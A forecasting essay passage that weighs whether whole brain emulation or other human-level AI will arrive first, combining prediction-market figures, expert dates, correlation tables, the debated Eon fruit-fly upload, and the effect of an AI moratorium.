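A panel could settle a question about emulation and AI in 2030, but its members would be predicting their colleagues' opinions. Anyone who thought the panel would underestimate emulation would score better by predicting that mistake than by giving their own view. A forecaster who uses this method should therefore ask for both a prediction of the panel's answer and a forecast of which route arrives first, and score them separately.

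## Forecasts of brain emulation against other AI

Few surveys about AI include a question on whether brain emulation or other human-level AI will arrive first, so most direct forecasts of the order come from volunteers on forecasting sites. Many more people have forecast when one or the other will arrive. Combining those dates gives an implied order, which can be compared with the direct forecasts.

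### Direct forecasts of the order

The largest group of forecasters answered a Metaculus question, open since November 2016, on whether emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. The forecast was 2% in October 2024. A year later, with 434 forecasters, one reading was 1.3% and another was 1%, a difference that may be only rounding. A shorter Metaculus question, "Will mind uploading happen before AGI?", also stood at 1%, with 88 forecasters.

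Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* is about whether "ems", Hanson's word for emulations, will come before de novo AGI. In October 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. Hanson's separate bet with Joshua Fox depends on who controls the most computing power.

Eth, who has published research on emulation and used to be more optimistic about it, explained an estimate of about 3% in a comment on Manifold. Eth argues that neurons did not evolve to be easy to copy, so they probably affect one another through many side channels that a model would have to reproduce. Eth, who cites Byrnes, also doubts that researchers could check all of that behaviour before somebody used the same knowledge to build another kind of AI.

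An older estimate comes from a two-day workshop that followed the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI. According to secondary accounts, participants gave neuromorphic AI an 85% chance of arriving before emulation. To come first overall, emulation would also have to arrive before de novo AI, so the estimate implies at most a 15% chance of that.

| Question | Date | Forecasters | Chance that emulation is first |
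|---|---|---|---|
| First route to human-level digital intelligence (Metaculus) | October 2025 | 434 | 1% |
| Mind uploading before AGI (Metaculus) | October 2025 | 88 | 1% |
| Ems before de novo AGI (Hanson–Barnett bet) | October 2024 | 71 | 3% |
| Emulation before any other AGI (Eth) | Undated comment | 1 | About 3% |
| Neuromorphic AI before emulation (workshop) | 2011 | Workshop group | At most 15%, by implication |

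The agreement among the first four rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of those forecasts come from one website, where the same people may have answered more than one question, and because none of the forecasters has a record of predicting races like this one.

Opinion can also vary greatly between groups. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller that asked which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. None of the most-cited AI authors chose emulation, but 46% of the people from a conference on general AI did. The survey didn't ask which approach would arrive first, but its results suggest that a forecast depends heavily on who is asked.

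### Arrival dates for emulation

Metaculus shows an unlabelled range of January 2042 to 2207 beside its median of November 2073. Ranges shown there normally cover the middle half of the combined forecast. If this one does, forecasters gave emulation a one-in-four chance of arriving before 2042 and the same chance of arriving after 2207 or never.

Schons calls the late 2040s an optimistic date and adds that a human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The forecast is for a generic brain, because researchers would almost certainly have to combine data from many individuals. An emulation of a particular person, with that person's memories, would come later.

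The Allen Institute, a research organisation that studies the brain, said in a May 2026 article that human brain emulation is probably a few decades away. The article adds little independent support, because it describes the report that Schons led, which one of the institute's researchers co-authored.

Play-money markets are much less consistent. In February 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 34% chance that somebody would upload a human mind before 2040. In July 2025, two other markets listed beside Manifold's *By what year will humanity successfully develop the first 'digital person'?* gave a 10% chance of uploading technology before 2040 and a 42% chance of an uploaded mind before 2045. Small differences in wording hardly explain the threefold gap between the two forecasts for 2040. The market with the 34% forecast seems to have had only six traders, so none of these numbers deserves much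 weight.

### Arrival dates for AI

AI forecasts have changed quickly, and recent ones still differ by a decade. In the November 2026 essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel hosted later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The only community forecast here is from July 2025, when a market on Manifold put the first human-level AI in 2038.

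In an earlier debate, Erdil and Barnett forecast when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median was 2055 to 2060 and Barnett's was 2035 to 2040. Full automation would presumably push growth above 5%, so Erdil seems to have since made his forecast at least 15 years earlier. Barnett is betting against Hanson, so one would expect him to forecast an early date for AI.

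### Combining the dates

Routes A and B from the running example are reasonable stand-ins for these forecasts. Route A's median arrival date is the end of 2034, between Patel's date and Erdil's. Route B's median is the end of 2066. Under Route B, emulation has about a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2048, Schons's optimistic date, and about a four-in-five chance by 2098, the end of the error range.

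A lognormal waiting time with a median of 47 years and a log-standard deviation of 1.7 matches the lower end of the Metaculus forecast's range but puts the upper end about 30 years too early. The lower end matters most for which technology arrives first. The next table combines both emulation forecasts with three median dates for AI, keeping AI's log-standard deviation at 0.8. It uses a correlation of 0.3, slightly higher than the 0.27 from the small joint model with computing as its only driver.

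| AI's median date | Emulation forecast | Emulation first if independent | With a correlation of 0.3 | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Schons | 1.5% | 0.5% | 12% |
| 2034 | Schons | 6.5% | 3.5% | 28% |
| 2040 | Schons | 15% | 11% | 47% |
| 2030 | Metaculus | 9.5% | 6.7% | 30% |
| 2034 | Metaculus | 17% | 14% | 43% |
| 2040 | Metaculus | 25% | 22% | 55% |

The lowest possible chance is below 3% in every row. Moving the median date for AI from 2030 to 2040 changes the answer far more than allowing for modest dependence does, so a forecaster with limited time should focus on estimating that date.

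The spread of the emulation forecast matters almost as much. If the Metaculus range covers the middle 80% of the forecast instead of the middle half, emulation's chance of arriving first in the row for 2034 falls from 17% to 7% assuming independence, and from 14% to 4% with the correlation. That is close to the result from Schons's dates.

The row with Schons's dates and a 2034 median for AI seems the best starting point, because the early part of the Metaculus forecast probably includes emulation achieved with help from AI (discussed below). Its 3.5% should still be reduced for two reasons. First, Schons's dates assume that researchers first succeed with a small brain. If that has an 80% chance, 3.5% becomes 2.8%. Second, emulation must also arrive before neuromorphic AI, which could benefit from the same research. An estimate of about 2% is therefore reasonable, though a different date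 for AI could easily make it 0.5% or 10%.

### Why the direct forecasts are lower

The gap between 2% or 3% and the direct forecast of 1% is too small to need a special explanation. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.54 would lower the 3.5% estimate to the 1.3% on Metaculus, and so would moving AI's median from the end of 2034 to the middle of 2032. A correlation of 0.36 would give Eth's 3%.

Rounding could also explain part of the gap. A displayed 1% can stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, a threefold range, and forecasters have little reason to be more precise. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is 3% but enters 1% expects to lose only 0.0004 points.

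Metaculus counts only cases in which some route succeeds before 2060. Excluding the later cases makes little difference for Schons's dates, lowering the independent result from 6.5% to about 6%. The cutoff would matter more to somebody who expected AI to take much longer.

The 14% or 17% chance calculated from Metaculus's own emulation dates is harder to reconcile with its forecast of 1%. Even a perfect correlation in the Gaussian copula gives emulation a 2.5% chance of coming first when the median for AI is 2034. The forecasters who expect an early emulation may expect AI to build it, in which case multiplying the separate forecasts overstates emulation's chance.

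This explanation conflicts with another Metaculus forecast, the 1% chance of uploading within five years of AGI. Suppose emulation has a 25% chance of arriving before 2042, a 1% chance of coming first and a 1% chance of arriving in AI's first five years. The remaining 23% must come from futures in which AI arrives before 2037 and emulation follows more than five years later. Under Route A, AI has a 61% chance of arriving that early. In those futures, emulation's annual hazard would have to jump from about 0.2% to about 10% as soon as the five years ended.

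More likely, different people answered the questions, or some forecasts are out of date. The question about emulation's date opened in 2019, and people who answered then may never have updated their forecasts. People who answered the direct question at least had to compare the two routes, so its 1% deserves more weight than a figure derived from inconsistent answers.

### Hanson's case for emulation first

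Hanson is the best-known defender of the opposite view. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that he guesses emulation will be available within a century and has expected other AGI to take a very long time, perhaps over a century. As of 2024, he still believed emulations would arrive before other forms of cheap AGI.

One argument for emulation arriving first is that it needs better scans, better models of cells and enough computing, but no theory of intelligence. Even Bostrom, who expects other AI to come first, wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that emulation would require "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". The second argument is that other AI seemed to be progressing slowly. In the 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson described asking AI researchers how far their own specialities had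 come towards human ability in 20 years. A typical answer was 5% to 10%, which at a constant rate implies that reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years.

Progress since then is strong evidence against the second part. AI systems now solve research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which would be unexpected at a constant rate of 5% to 10% every 20 years. Hanson could reply that mathematics is a narrow part of human work. That objection has some merit, but it supports a later date for full automation, such as Erdil's 2040, much better than a wait of centuries.

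The first part depends on whether researchers can copy a brain without learning how it works, which Byrnes doubts. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (Grace, 2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano likewise thought that engineers would probably learn useful principles from the brain before an emulation became cheap enough to replace people. AISafety.info compares this to flight, where someone who had nearly built a mechanical bird would already know enough to build an aeroplane, which is simpler.

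Christiano also described how Hanson could be right. If scanning and computing became good enough while neuroscience stayed poor, an emulation could work before anyone understood how it worked. Grace likened this to stealing a technology instead of designing it, since early progress in picking a lock gives no benefit until the lock opens. Emulation might then arrive with little warning, and the weakness of today's brain models would be less reliable evidence that it is far off. But researchers would still have to check that the emulation works, and they currently lack the recordings of living brains to do so.

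Hanson's use of the word "cheap" creates a further difficulty. The median forecast of 41 Metaculus forecasters was that an hour of the first emulation's subjective time would cost $7,620. If that cost halved every two years, it would take about 15 years to fall to $50. So even if emulation arrived before other AI, other AI could still be the first to produce cheap human-level workers.

### The uploaded fly

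News about small brains could change these forecasts. In March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) describes a simulation that connects a published wiring map of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Every simulated neuron follows the same simple rule: it adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Andregg reported "91% behavior accuracy" but did not define the measure.

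The program repeats a four-step loop every 15 milliseconds, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026):

1. Virtual sugar or dust activates the fly's sensory neurons.
2. The activity spreads through the wiring map of about 140,000 neurons.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk forward", "turn" or "groom".
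4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon used only a small subset. Separate controllers in the virtual body compute how to move the joints. The wiring map did not include the fly's body, so Eon could not trace the neurons that drive its muscles. The simulated fly cannot fly or form long-term memories.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that walking and grooming are routines already programmed into the body, which the brain model only switches on. With such a body, even a random signal could produce what looks like fly behaviour. The virtual world was also so simple that it may have allowed only one sensible action at each moment. The glowing neurons in the video came from a second model, of the fly's visual system, not the one that controlled the body.

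These objections are convincing. A useful test would be to shuffle the wiring and see whether the simulated fly still reached its food. If it did, its success did not depend on the map. The Carboncopies Foundation wants a stricter test that compares activity inside the model with activity inside real flies, including when the fly is not performing a task. To count as an upload, the model would also need the memories or connection strengths of one individual.

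Some of Eon's advisers were uneasy. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment.

Eon's fruit fly demonstration should barely change a forecast of whether brain emulation or other AI arrives first. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model comes from a paper published in *Nature* in 2024. The new part was the link to a body, and Eon had not released the code for it. Even if such a demonstration were twice as likely in futures where emulation comes first as in futures where other AI does, it would raise a 1% chance of emulation coming first only to about 2%. Since the main components already existed, the ratio of those likelihoods is probably much closer to one.

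Eon's plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years, by about March 2028, would matter far more if it succeeded. But a mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and Schons estimates that just mapping its brain would take about five years. Schons expects accurate emulations of even flies or young fish to take three to eight years, so Eon would have to emulate a mouse before the earliest date in that range.

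The company could still run 70 million simple neurons with partly guessed wiring in 2028, as the Fudan researchers did for a human brain, and connect them to a virtual mouse. A loosely worded forecasting question might count this as an emulation, though it would not be a faithful one. Andregg is more cautious about the human brain. Asked when a full model of its wiring might exist, he said that it depended on funding and that the biggest uncertainty was how to model neurons.

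A genuine mouse emulation in 2028 would justify revising the estimate sharply. Schons forecasts that the first human emulation will follow the first mouse emulation by roughly 10 to 15 years. If that gap stayed the same, a human emulation could arrive between about 2038 and 2043, which overlaps with the later forecasts for AI.

### Criteria that AI already meets

The estimate of 2% assumes that human-level AI has not yet arrived. By some criteria it has:

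| Criterion for AI | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Expert performance in some intellectual fields | Yes, including mathematics and programming |
| Most or all core human cognitive capabilities | Disputed |
| Every task done better and more cheaply than by human workers | No |
| US economic growth above 5% a year | No |
| More computing power under AI control than under human control | No |

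Emulation has already lost by the first criterion but still has time by any of the last three, though probably not much if Patel is right. In the earlier debate, Erdil doubted that AI was close because it was progressing slowly in autonomy, common sense and routine physical work. Some of those doubts now seem less justified, since AI agents complete long software projects. Physical work remains an obstacle to full automation, but it matters less for a test of cognitive ability.

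The Metaculus question uses the second criterion, so the dispute affects the forecast directly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a judge will eventually decide that AI had met it by the end of 2026. Emulation cannot come first in those cases, so an estimate of 2% falls to 1.2%. This drop could explain most of the remaining gap between the combined estimate and the direct forecast.

### What a long moratorium would do

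A moratorium on advanced AI is the most plausible way for emulation to gain a serious chance of arriving first, but the effect depends on what happens to AI research during the moratorium. The table uses Schons's dates for emulation and a median of 2034 for AI. It assumes that the two dates are otherwise independent and that the moratorium starts now and does not affect brain research. In the middle column, AI research stops completely and later resumes where it left off. In the right-hand column, ideas and chips keep improving, so any AI that would have arrived during the moratorium arrives as soon as it ends.

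| Length of moratorium | Emulation first if AI progress stops | Emulation first if AI is ready when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 10 years | 18% | 8% |
| 20 years | 34% | 18% |
| 30 years | 50% | 35% |

Slowing AI for ten years would make little difference unless governments stopped nearly all progress. Even after 30 years, emulation would have at most a 50% chance of arriving first. A complete halt might also slow emulation by depriving researchers of new AI tools for tracing neurons, in which case the figures in the middle column are too high.

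Traders on Manifold may also have had a ban on AI in mind when they gave emulation a 38% chance of arriving before 2053, on condition that no other human-level AI exists yet. The lognormal curve fitted to Metaculus's dates gives a similar 36%, without adjusting for what one could infer from the absence of AI.

An overall forecast has to weight the effect of a moratorium by the probability that one happens. A 5% chance of a 20-year moratorium would add between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points to emulation's chance of coming first. That increase is comparable to the entire 1% forecast on Metaculus, so anyone who thinks a long and effective moratorium is a realistic possibility should give emulation a higher chance than 1%.
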